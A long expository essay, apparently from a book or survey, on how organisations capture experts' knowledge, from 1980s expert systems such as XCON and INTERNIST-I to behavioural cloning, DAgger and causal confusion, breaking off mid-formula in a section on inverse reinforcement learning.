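Paul Compton, an Australian computer scientist, came to a more radical conclusion while maintaining an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. He noticed that experts justified their conclusions rather than reporting how they had reached them, and that the justification depended on the context, especially on which other conclusion they were arguing against. A person asked why an animal is a dog might correctly mention barking to somebody who thinks it is a cat, and a collar to somebody who thinks it is a wolf, but neither answer describes how the person recognised the dog.

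This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding, but Compton built a method on it. If experts are good at justifying one conclusion over another, a program should prompt them for that justification and keep each answer in the context where they gave it. He and his colleagues called the method ripple-down rules.

When the thyroid makes too little of its hormone T4, the body usually produces more of another hormone, TSH. In a simplified example, an expert sees an untreated patient with high TSH and low T4 and adds a rule to the system that these results mean an underactive thyroid. The system keeps that patient's case. A new patient has the same results but already takes thyroxine, which replaces the missing hormone. The system reports an underactive thyroid, and the expert objects that the useful conclusion is that the dose may be too low.

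The program now displays the new patient beside the stored one and lists the differences. The expert picks "takes thyroxine", and the program attaches an exception to the rule that gave the wrong report. Later, another patient turns out to have started the tablets only last week, so the expert adds an exception to the exception:

- If TSH is high and T4 is low, report an underactive thyroid.
  - Except if the patient takes thyroxine: report that the dose may be too low.
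    - Except if treatment began last week: report that it is too early to judge the dose.

The program uses the last exception that applies. A new exception can affect only cases that reach the rule above it, and the expert must choose a condition that leaves the stored patient's report unchanged. This largely avoids the unforeseen side effects that MYCIN's editors had to worry about. The expert can also add exceptions without a knowledge engineer.

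Gaines mentions an early experiment in encoding an oil company's procedures manual, in which rules with exceptions were the most natural form. In 2000 he cited ripple-down rules as evidence that computers could take over human expertise in some fields, although the large-scale transfer hoped for in the 1980s had not happened.

The method depends on someone who reads the system's reports and can tell when one is wrong. It can be very accurate on the kinds of case an expert has corrected, but it stops improving when the last person qualified to check the reports leaves. The exceptions also don't include the reasons for them, so the one about thyroxine would not cover a new replacement drug with a different name.

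### Which methods get more?

In the late 1980s, the psychologists Mike Burton and Nigel Shadbolt and their colleagues compared elicitation methods in controlled experiments. They tested structured interviews, thinking aloud, sorting cards into groups, and laddering, in which the interviewer repeatedly asks for broader and narrower categories. They turned the transcripts into simple rules and compared how much each method produced for the time it took. Thinking aloud did worst, while card sorting and laddering, which experts often find artificial, compared well with interviews.

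This does not contradict Ericsson and Simon, who had claimed that thinking aloud was trustworthy but not that it was complete. They quoted the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a record is reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. The comparisons have a similar limit. They measured how much usable knowledge people had put into words, so they could rank the methods but could not reveal anything that all the methods had missed. A method that produces many rules may also be collecting textbook knowledge.

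Richard Clark, an educational psychologist, and his colleagues tried to measure what experts leave out. In a study published in 2012, trauma surgeons described how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery in the leg. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory alone, five had instruments and visual aids, and one went through a cognitive task analysis. The four who relied on memory alone omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

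The standard was the description from the tenth surgeon's interview, which an eleventh surgeon had approved. A step counted as omitted if it was in that description but missing from a colleague's. Some of these gaps were surely real omissions, but others might have been differences in practice, since two good surgeons need not make the same decisions in the same order. The design also could not detect an omission if the tenth surgeon forgot a decision and the eleventh did not notice.

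In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan, Clark and others used a broader standard. They filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway through the neck, then compiled a list of 46 steps from interviews with those surgeons and three more. While teaching, the three surgeons left out an average of 3.6 of the five decision steps. In the later interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps before the interviewer began prompting them and 31 afterwards.

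Good questions clearly helped, but a third of the list was still missing from the average surgeon's account. Prompting may fail to reach some of what each surgeon knows, or the combined list may include steps that some surgeons do not take. Filming real operations would help settle which, but only for visible actions. A video can show that a surgeon paused and changed instruments, but not why. In either case, an organisation that interviews only one departing expert should expect gaps.

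Researchers who lack a complete account of an expert's knowledge can still test whether people learn more from the knowledge they elicited. A 2013 meta-analysis by Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon compared training based on cognitive task analysis with other training. The average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, which would put a typical trainee taught this way ahead of about 81% of those taught in other ways. The benefit varied considerably with the method of analysis and the setting, and there were not many studies. Some of the advantage may have come from better-organised courses.

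These studies used trainees' performance as the standard, so the result does not depend on any expert's account being complete. But trainees can make up for some of what the account leaves out. Doyle noted that people who follow an expert's written rules unconsciously use common sense to fill gaps and correct obvious blunders. He thought computers were better at exposing flaws in the rules because they do neither.

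## Expert systems for retiring specialists and what became of them, 1980 to 2010

By the mid-1980s, companies were buying expert systems partly to avoid depending on particular people. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, quotes the claim, in a brochure from an artificial intelligence conference in Texas, that expert systems "don't get sick, resign, or take early retirement." Several projects of the period aimed to encode one named person's knowledge, usually because that person was about to leave.

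### Campbell's cooker specialist

Aldo Cimino had worked for the Campbell Soup Company for 44 years and was due to retire. He specialised in the large cookers that sterilise canned soup. Oravec writes in *Canning Knowledge* that Campbell reportedly wanted to replace Cimino with a system instead of training apprentices.

Engineers from Texas Instruments began interviewing Cimino in late 1984 and had a system of 151 rules within about a year. Oravec describes it as gauging how long to cook the products, but the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985), the wall text of an exhibition, describes it as diagnosing faults in the cookers. The museum's sample rule supports the second description. Under that rule, the valve is faulty if the temperature is wrong at one of the cooling sprays, the air signals into and out of the spray's controller are correct, and the valve is not open.

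A competent instrument technician could probably have worked that out, but the museum may have picked an easy rule for visitors, so it is poor evidence of what the other 150 rules contained. There seems to be no published test of the system on held-out cases, and no public record of how long Campbell's plants used it or who corrected it when the equipment changed. *Expert Systems and Knowledge-Based Engineering (1984-1991)* (Oravec, 2014) links the system to the period's enthusiasm for "canned experts", which critics already called hype.

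The decision not to train apprentices may have mattered more than anything the rules left out. An apprentice who had spent a few years with Cimino could have recognized when the program's advice was wrong.

### General Electric's locomotive engineer

Dave Smith was General Electric's authority on repairing its diesel-electric locomotives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Program Is at Cutting Edge of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he announced that he was retiring, and researchers spent two years transferring his knowledge to a computer.

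Two of those researchers, Piero Bonissone and Harold Johnson, described the result at a 1983 workshop, in a paper printed in the Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*. Their program, DELTA, had about 530 rules. Some 330 diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and the other 200 ran a help system. They described the rules as "partially representing" the knowledge of a senior field service engineer and planned to expand them to about 1,200.

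A mechanic first answered a fixed set of questions about the locomotive's number, model year and symptoms. The answers determined which kinds of fault the program checked, such as an operator's error or an engine that could not make power. It then worked backwards from each one, as MYCIN did, prompting the mechanic for measurements as needed. A mechanic who did not know where a part was could press a help key to see a drawing of it or a film of the repair from a video disc. Because the films showed the repairs, the rules could leave out much of Smith's manual skill.

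General Electric delivered a field version, CATS-1, to its locomotive division in July 1983. *Are Maintenance Expert Systems Practical Now?* (Waldes, Lustgarten and Stolfo, 1985) reports that it suited mechanics of varying skill and was also used to train new ones. *Artificial Intelligence Research at General Electric* (Sweet, 1985) reports that field tests had validated the system and that two railroads had received prototypes, but gives no figure for how often the system was right or how often it agreed with Smith.

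The software has a longer documented history than Smith's rules. General Electric's engineers drew on DELTA to make two general tools for building expert systems, and used one of them to start developing diagnostic systems for gas turbines and aircraft engines. Bonissone also used the underlying concept in a Pentagon project on battle planning. There seems to be no public record of what the two railroads did with their prototypes or when anyone last used the rules.

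In *ICARUS*, a later General Electric paper, Varma (1999) explains why the company wanted to move away from rules for diagnosing locomotives. Accurate rules existed for only a small percentage of the ways a locomotive could fail, and frequent changes to the machines made the rules hard to maintain. Earlier rule-based systems had taken a few years to develop for particular models. In 1999 General Electric still relied on skilled field engineers who had learned to diagnose locomotives through experience. Varma does not name CATS-1, and his system worked from fault codes that newer locomotives recorded automatically, so the paper does not show that Smith's rules failed.

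General Electric changed its method of encoding with ICARUS, the replacement Varma describes. The program compared a locomotive's recent fault codes with about 500 past cases taken from repair records. The right repair was among its top three suggestions about 80% of the time, after the team excluded repairs that the codes could not predict. General Electric still had five specialists diagnose the same locomotives independently each day so that the team could compare their answers with the program's.

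### Jack Myers and INTERNIST-I

The most ambitious of these projects, INTERNIST-I, dealt with almost all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, who had been chairman of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh and was known as an exceptional diagnostician, began working on it with the computer scientist Harry Pople in the early 1970s. The physician Randolph Miller joined them later. By 1982 they had put about 15 person-years into the program, and it covered some 500 diseases and 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results.

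INTERNIST-I stored a profile of each disease instead of if-then rules. Myers and his colleagues gave every finding in a profile two numbers. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding should make a doctor suspect the disease, and frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Fever, for example, is common in pneumonia but also in many other illnesses, so it would have a high frequency and a low evoking strength. The team based the profiles on the medical literature and Myers's judgment, and revised them after trying them on cases.

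The program ranked the diseases by giving each one credit for the findings it explained. It subtracted points for findings the disease should have produced but the patient did not have, and for important findings the disease left unexplained. It then prompted for information that would help separate the leading candidates.

Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic exercises. Pathologists had confirmed 43 diagnoses among the patients. The program found 25 of them, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts the journal had invited to discuss the cases found 35. Confirmed diagnoses were a better standard than the specialists' votes used to evaluate MYCIN, but the test measured only accuracy and did not show how closely the program's reasoning resembled Myers's.

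The three men concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for use with patients. It could not reason about where in the body a problem was or how an illness developed over time, it sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, and it could not explain its conclusions. Johnson describes less cautious press reports that Caduceus, the name of the program's successor, contained 80% of the knowledge in internal medicine and could solve most of the journal's monthly cases. The claim about the cases was just about true of the 43 diagnoses, but a program with profiles of most diseases still lacks much of the knowledge a physician uses.

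What happened to Myers's profiles is much better documented than what happened to Cimino's or Smith's rules. In the 1980s Miller, Myers and another physician, Fred Masarie, adapted the profiles for Quick Medical Reference, a program for personal computers that doctors could also use as an electronic textbook. Miller and Masarie argued in 1990 that developers should give up what they called the "Greek Oracle" model, in which a doctor gives the program the facts and waits for a diagnosis. They wanted the doctor to stay in charge and use the program for particular parts of the problem. A company sold Quick Medical Reference until the early 2000s, a few years after Myers died in 1998.

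The profiles survived a change of program and outlasted Myers for a while. They had an advantage over the industrial systems because Myers kept working on them for years after the first version, and other physicians learned to write and revise them with him.

### The cost of keeping XCON right

XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check customers' computer orders, has the best-documented maintenance history. An order could involve about 90 components, and XCON added any missing parts and worked out where everything should go. Digital did not build XCON to replace a retiring expert, and the company always had staff who could tell when the program was wrong.

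Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that the first prototype of XCON, tested in 1980 under the name R1, had about 750 rules. The system grew to about 3,500 rules and took over 50 person-years of work. Just under 40% of the added rules made major refinements to what the system knew, and another 10% made minor ones. About 35% handled types of computer that were new to XCON, and 15% extended its job to tasks such as laying out cables.

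Roughly half the growth in rules therefore improved how XCON did its original job, and more thorough elicitation at the start might have supplied some of those rules. The rest came about because Digital changed what it wanted the system to do. Some of these could also have been written earlier, because they covered the PDP-11, an older family of computers.

The rate at which XCON's rules changed did not fall as the system matured. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. Digital had a group that monitored XCON's mistakes and sorted them by cause, such as a wrong description of a part or a gap in the rules. For each kind of mistake, a particular person was responsible for finding the right information and changing the system.

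XCON was worth the money for Digital. By 1986 it configured over 97% of orders for one major line of computers, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. But Bobrow and colleagues described the maintenance cost as high, even though Digital had chosen rules partly because they were supposed to be easy to change. A company that built such a system because its only expert was leaving would have faced similar upkeep without the staff to do it.

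A knowledge base can also become obsolete suddenly. Researchers at Xerox spent three months on a program to diagnose faults in a computer disk whose repairs were taking up 30% to 50% of a repair group's resources. The project then paused for three months, and by the time the researchers returned, Xerox had replaced the disk with a simpler one that hardly needed diagnosing.

Some systems did last. *Process Diagnosis System (PDS)*, by Thompson, Frolich and colleagues, describes the 30-year history of a program that predicts and diagnoses equipment failures from sensor readings. Its builders found that the sensors failed more often than the equipment, so the program had to diagnose the sensors too. Five of the paper's six authors worked for Siemens Energy, which suggests that the company still had people who understood the program.

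### Naur's argument that a program can die

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that programs in general need such people. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the problem and how the program deals with it. He called this understanding a theory, using the term as Ryle did. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory can do something intelligently and also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it.

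Naur held that programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part of it relates to the world outside, say why each part is the way it is, and see how best to change the program when somebody wants something new. Seeing how best to change it depends on noticing that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur argued that no set of rules, and therefore no document, could capture every such resemblance.

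His main example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a compiler that worked well, and group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on a different machine. Group B received the full text of the program, its documentation, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A.

Group B studied all this and proposed how to add the new features. In several important cases, its proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. Members of group A saw the problem immediately and proposed simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group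 A found that the original structure was still visible, but that the many additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and gives useful results. The death becomes apparent when somebody needs to change the program intelligently. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and he advised a new team to consider discarding the old program and solving the problem afresh.

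One objection to Naur is that programmers often take over software whose original developers have left, and many of them manage. Besides reading the documentation, they run the program, change something, see what breaks and gradually learn how it works. Naur could reply that they are building a new theory, not recovering the old one. That may be right, but it makes his claim less alarming, since an organisation usually needs an adequate theory, whether or not it is the original. His evidence is also thin. Group B may have been less able or less careful than group A, and Naur had no comparison with a team that learned a compiler successfully from its text.

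His argument is stronger for expert systems than for compilers, because a programmer who misunderstands a compiler can test it on programs whose correct output is known, whereas someone who changes one of Cimino's rules may have no way to find out whether the new advice is good until a cooker fails. The text of the rules is even less help if it omits the reasons for them, as MYCIN's did.

### Weapons laboratories without tests

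The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons design, a much larger body of expertise. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they interviewed dozens of current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and many designers were approaching retirement.

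These laboratories had detailed drawings, reports and computer models, but the designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the work depended on judgment, because the models were approximations and somebody had to decide how far to trust them in each case. Newcomers acquired that judgment over years of working beside experienced designers and comparing predictions with test results. Without tests, young designers could still learn what their older colleagues believed, but they had far fewer chances to find out when those beliefs were wrong.

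MacKenzie and Spinardi also argued from history that documents did not contain all the knowledge needed to build a nuclear bomb. If the documents had, a country with them should have been able to repeat the work much faster than the people who did it first. The Soviet Union had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it took about four years after the war to test a bomb, slightly longer than the American wartime project. Britain took about five years, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

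These comparisons are imperfect because both countries also had to find materials and build factories, which caused much of the delay. The interviews are better evidence that judgment mattered, although designers who opposed the end of testing had an interest in saying so. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation of designers left without successors, later designers would have to reinvent part of the knowledge, which might be slow and difficult even with the documents in front of them.

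### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. A facility at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989 and then closed. When the United States government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it had to make more Fogbank.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency responsible for making Fogbank had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost of the programme and delayed it by at least a year.

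The lack of records was only part of the trouble. Los Alamos National Laboratory's own account, published in 2009, describes how engineers reconstructed the old process, built a new facility and still got material that was not always right. They eventually traced the difference to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The finished material needed the impurity, but modern purification removed it. The original makers had made good Fogbank for years without knowing that the impurity mattered.

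An interviewer at Oak Ridge in 1989 could have recorded the steps, the settings and the workers' remedies for bad batches, which would probably have saved some of the time and money. But the workers could not have mentioned the impurity's role, because none of them knew about it. The problem goes beyond tacit knowledge in the usual sense, because the workers depended on a fact about their supplies that was not part of their skill. Collins's laser builders were in a similar position until one of them noticed the transformer's inductance.

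The engineers found the answer by investigating the material and the process, and came to understand something about Fogbank that its first makers did not. Organisations can prepare for such investigations by keeping samples of ingredients and finished products, and records of where their supplies came from.

### Losses that better elicitation could have prevented

Some gaps in these systems arose because their builders did not consult other experts early enough. Schlumberger's Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted the tilt of rock layers in oil wells, was initially based on one expert's knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues report that its builders learned only late in the project that his style differed greatly from that of several other experts. They recommend observing more than one expert early on, but this is impossible when only one remains.

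They also describe a good way to find what interviews have missed. For Pride, a system that helped Xerox engineers design the paper paths in copiers, the knowledge engineers wrote down the experts' knowledge in a document of more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendices. Then they tried to solve new design problems by following the document strictly. Wherever the document left them stuck, the experts had been using knowledge they had not mentioned. General Electric could have done the same with Smith before he left, and might have found some of the missing 670 rules.

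INTERNIST-I had trouble with time and anatomy because of how it encoded knowledge. Myers could certainly have explained how a disease progresses, as medical textbooks do at length, but a profile made of findings and numbers could not represent the explanation. More interviews would have produced more profiles with the same limitation.

No interview could have provided rules for computers that Digital had not yet designed, or for locomotives that General Electric built after Smith retired. An expert's reasons would help a successor work out some of those rules, but someone still has to work them out and check them. Naur's programmers and the weapons designers learned to do this by working on real problems with people who already could, so an organization needs to arrange such training before the expert leaves. Campbell could have had Cimino train an apprentice and correct the program in the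 same year.

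## Learning from what experts do, 1980 to 2026

Experts who train apprentices usually spend little time stating rules. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, observes that most of the teaching consists of well-chosen examples in a sensible order. Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh had studied how well experts could state their own rules and concluded that the more complex a skill was, the larger the share of it that nobody could put into words. He wanted experts to supply decisions instead and a program to work out the rules from them, a method computer scientists call rule induction.

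### Soybean diseases

In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published the best-known test of rule induction against interviewing experts, using diseased soybean plants in Illinois. They described each plant by 35 features, such as the month, the rainfall and the colour of any stem cankers. A plant pathologist had diagnosed each plant with one of 15 diseases. Michalski and Chilausky gave an induction program 290 cases and held out 340. According to *Simple data mining examples and datasets* (Chakrabarti, 2009), they picked training cases that differed as much as possible from one another.

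To find a rule for brown spot, the program started with one plant that had the disease and looked for a general description that fitted this plant but no training case of any other disease. It set aside all the brown spot cases the description covered, then repeated the process with one of the remaining cases until none were left. The finished rule joined the descriptions with "or".

The researchers also interviewed a pathologist and wrote his account as rules. The table gives the results for the held-out cases from Michalski, Davis and colleagues' 1983 paper, *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*.

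| | Rules from the pathologist's account | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.9 | 2.64 |
| No diagnosis at all | 2.1% | 0% |

The pathologist's rules nearly always listed the right disease, so he had evidently mentioned the important symptoms. But the rules ranked it first much less often. His account distinguished crucial symptoms from confirming ones, and the researchers may have caused some of the ranking errors by assuming that crucial symptoms should count for 80% of the score and confirming ones for 20%.

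Michie describes an earlier run, from 1976, in which the induced rules misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants, while the rules of the pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, were right 83% of the time. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's rules as his reference material. Chakrabarti writes in a textbook that Jacobsen "allegedly" did so.

These results show that the pathologists' diagnoses contained more usable information than Jacobsen's description of how to make them. If Jacobsen had retired, a file of his cases would have been more useful than a transcript of his interviews, at least for those 15 diseases. The results do not show that the program diagnosed diseases better than Jacobsen, because the correct answers were pathologists' diagnoses.

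The induced rules had weaknesses that the test could not reveal. The rule for purple seed stain had two alternative descriptions, and the second did not mention purple. It required only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. This presumably worked because few plants in the collection with other diseases fit that description, but a plant with a disease from outside the collection might fit it too. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the notes to the public version of the data, lists 19 diseases, and Mooney (1990) noticed that the 1980 paper covers only 15. The other four had only 17 cases in total.

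Mistakes in the records were another danger. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passed on an analysis by Marion Edwards, who had found contradictions in the public data. In 144 cases the stem was recorded as normal although the plant had fallen over, probably because somebody had swapped the codes for yes and no. For one leaf disease, the pathologist's rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. The public cases fitted the induced rule, but a second file, which Edwards got from Michalski, fitted the pathologist's.

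Edwards could not tell which was right. She also could not reproduce the published scores for the pathologist's rules, and suspected the public data differed from the original. But if the rainfall records were wrong, the program had learned the mistake, and testing it on held-out cases with the same mistake would have made the mistake look correct.

Rule induction still required interviews. Michie knew of no source other than specialists for the list of features to record, although they often named more than the program needed. Dawes had found much the same with weighted formulas. An induced rule cannot include a feature that nobody thought to record, and most of the laser builders would have left out the transformer's inductance.

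Somebody also has to decide whether the program should learn from the expert's answers or from what actually happened. Michie's example is Helmut Braun, a student who built a system to predict the Dow Jones share index. Braun had several years of a professional forecaster's predictions and could also look up how the index had moved. He trained one version of the system on the predictions and another on the index's actual movements, but only the first was a copy of the forecaster.

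### Copying pilots

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Claude Sammut, Scott Hurst, Dana Kedzier and Michie applied induction to a skill that unfolds over time. Three people each flew a simulated light aircraft 30 times on the same route, taking off, climbing, turning back and landing. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator recorded the action and the state of the aircraft shortly before. The flights produced about 90,000 records.

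The researchers divided the flight into seven stages. For each pilot, a program built 28 decision trees, one for each of four controls in each stage. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the aircraft is below a certain height, that ends in an action. To build a tree, the program finds the question that best separates the records by action, splits the records by the answer, and repeats this for each group.

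A decision tree can fit its records too closely. Chakrabarti shows one built from 40 Canadian labour contracts. For contracts with long working hours, it predicts that paying half of a health plan is good but that paying all or none of it is bad. To avoid this, the program prunes branches that rest on too little evidence.

The trees could fly the whole route, and more smoothly than the pilots they had learned from. Sammut and his colleagues called this the clean-up effect. The pilots sometimes lost attention and had to correct the results, but these actions were so irregular that pruning removed them from the trees. Goldberg's formulas had outperformed the clinicians they copied for a similar reason.

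Training a program to predict an expert's action from the situation became known as behavioural cloning. The clones did not represent the pilot's goals. They had learned, for example, to turn at a certain distance from the runway, a rule that does not help in reaching a different airport. Sammut and others later tried to learn the pilot's goals separately from the actions that achieve them, and to let people add knowledge by hand.

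### How small mistakes grow

Diagnosing one soybean plant doesn't affect the next plant, but each action a pilot takes changes what happens next. A clone that drifts off course gets into situations that the pilot avoided. It has no examples to follow there, so it is likely to make a worse mistake.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the clone picks the wrong action with probability *ε* in the situations an expert would meet. In the worst case, one mistake spoils every remaining step, adding a penalty of up to *T*. The clone has *T* chances to make that mistake, so the expected extra penalty is at most *T* × *ε* × *T*, or *T*²*ε*.

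With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, this bound is 100, the same as the cost of failing at every step, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The actual cost can be lower and still serious. A clone that drives off the road at its first mistake and never gets back has a 63% chance of leaving the road within 100 steps, and it spends an average of 37 steps off the road. Yet an engineer who tested this clone on held-out moments from the expert's own drives would find 99% agreement.

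The same researchers, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a clone on the records.
2. The clone performs the task and gets into situations of its own.
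3. The expert states what to do in each of those situations.
4. The program adds the answers to the records and trains a new clone on all of them.
5. The clone, expert and program repeat steps 2 to 4.

The extra cost is then at most *uTε*, where *ε* is the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. If *u* is 1 and *ε* is still 0.01, the bound over 100 steps is 1 instead of 100.

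Both conditions matter. The clone may have a higher error rate in the situations it gets itself into, because they can be harder than the expert's. *u* is small only if the expert could recover from the mistake. If one wrong turn leads over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human player as the expert. Training a standard clone on more ordinary laps barely improved it, because the laps all looked alike, but the DAgger clone stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of correction.

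The remedy requires an expert who is still available after the first clone exists. Nobody knows which situations a clone will get into until it runs, so an archive cannot be relied on to show what the expert would do in them. Ripple-down rules depended on the expert in much the same way. An organisation that records a specialist for a year but builds the clone only after the specialist retires has missed the stage at which the specialist could help most.

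Engineers can sometimes calculate the missing answers. Dean Pomerleau, whose neural network steered a van in the late 1980s, altered the recorded camera images so that the van appeared off-centre, then used geometry to work out how to steer back. This works for lanes because the position of the road determines the correct response, but it would not produce a physician's response to a treatment that has begun to go wrong.

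### When records may be enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that records alone can be a better basis for copying long tasks than most researchers had long inferred from the *T*²*ε* result. The bound is correct for a clone known only to have a certain error rate per step, but a better way of training can produce a much lower error rate.

They trained the clone with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the clone more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the program chooses from a limited set of candidate strategies that includes the expert's. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in 5% of runs will almost certainly contradict at least one of 200 recorded runs, however long the runs are. With enough records, the clone is therefore unlikely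 to depart from the expert at any point in a run. Its shortfall relative to the expert then grows in proportion to *T*, not *T*², and does not grow if the total at stake is fixed. Under these conditions, access to the expert brings no general advantage.

The requirement that the clone be able to represent the expert's strategy is hard to meet. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments with simulated walking bodies in which clones had less information than the expert. Cloning did fairly well on an easy body and poorly on a humanoid and a dog, and its errors grew with the length of the task. Earlier experiments, in which the clone could represent the expert's strategy, had found little such growth. The growth was therefore probably due more to the mismatch between clone and expert than to a shortage of records. A mismatch is likely with human experts too, since they may judge by a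 smell or a patient's colour that no database includes, and more years of the same records would not add that information.

Human experts also make slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed how many recorded runs a clone needs to perform as well as the expert would without slips, when the expert takes a random wrong action on a fraction *η* of steps. In the worst case, for a task of *T* steps, the number is proportional to (1 − *η*) raised to the power −(*T* + 2). If the expert slips on 5% of steps, the clone needs about 190 times as many runs for a 100-step task as it would if the expert never slipped, and about 32,000 times as many for a 200-step task. At that rate, fewer than 1% of 100-step runs would contain no slips, so the records rarely show where a faultless run leads.

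If the clone can instead query the expert in situations the clone itself reaches, the number of rounds grows only with about the square of the task's length, even though the expert still makes mistakes. In experiments on arithmetic and school mathematics, with language models as experts, this training also did much better than copying when the expert was noisy.

This theorem covers tasks in which a slip leads permanently off course. It does not conflict with the clean-up effect, in which clones trained on pilots' faulty flights flew better than the pilots. The pilots soon got back on course after a slip, so the rest of the record still showed what to do there. Copying experts from records is therefore safer when their mistakes are easily undone.

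Other recent work looks for safer ways to use a clone when nobody can correct it. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a control task, and that a clone reduces this growth if it predicts actions from earlier states, for instance by planning several actions at once. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses the expert's records from old conditions, and records from new conditions that lack the expert's answers, to learn when a clone should stop under the new conditions. Stopping only helps if someone can then take over.

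### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A clone can also match the expert's actions closely because it has found a pattern that the expert does not use. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion in a 2019 paper. In their example, a clone learns to drive from images taken inside a car, where a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The clone can predict braking very well from the light. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it does not brake for a pedestrian.

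A second clone that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road. It would agree with the driver slightly less often on held-out images but drive much better. The researchers found this pattern in Atari games when they added the player's previous action to the screen. Clones with this extra information predicted the expert's moves more accurately but scored worse when they played. Choosing the clone that agreed with the expert more often on held-out cases would therefore mean choosing the worse player.

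Their solution was to train a clone that could work with any subset of the cues, then find out which subset the expert relied on. They did this either by asking the expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions, or by letting the clone play and checking its score. Many professional tasks have no quick score, so for those the method needs the expert.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s research project that trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler statistical model scored 0.77. But another program learned readable rules from the same records, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

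Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have removed the care that produced it. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided not to use it because they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found.

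Testing on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because they had received the same care. Someone had to read the rule and know enough medicine to find it absurd. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues presented a model that was about as accurate as the best alternatives and showed the effect of each feature as a graph, so that a doctor could find and remove such patterns. The graphs make checking much easier, but someone qualified still has to do it.

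The brake light depends on the driver braking, and the low death rate behind the asthma rule depends on the doctors' decisions. A system that relies on these patterns breaks them when it takes over from the expert.

### Inferring what the expert wants

A clone that had the expert's goal could adapt when circumstances changed. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that goal from the expert's behaviour. It searches for a reward, a number for how desirable each state of affairs is, that would explain what the expert did. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that maximises it. Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng used related methods to teach a model helicopter aerobatics from a human pilot's imperfect demonstrations, and it flew some manoeuvres better than the pilot.

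Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the mathematics in 2000. For a task with a limited number of states, an expert's behaviour is the best possible for a reward *R* if, for every alternative action *a*,

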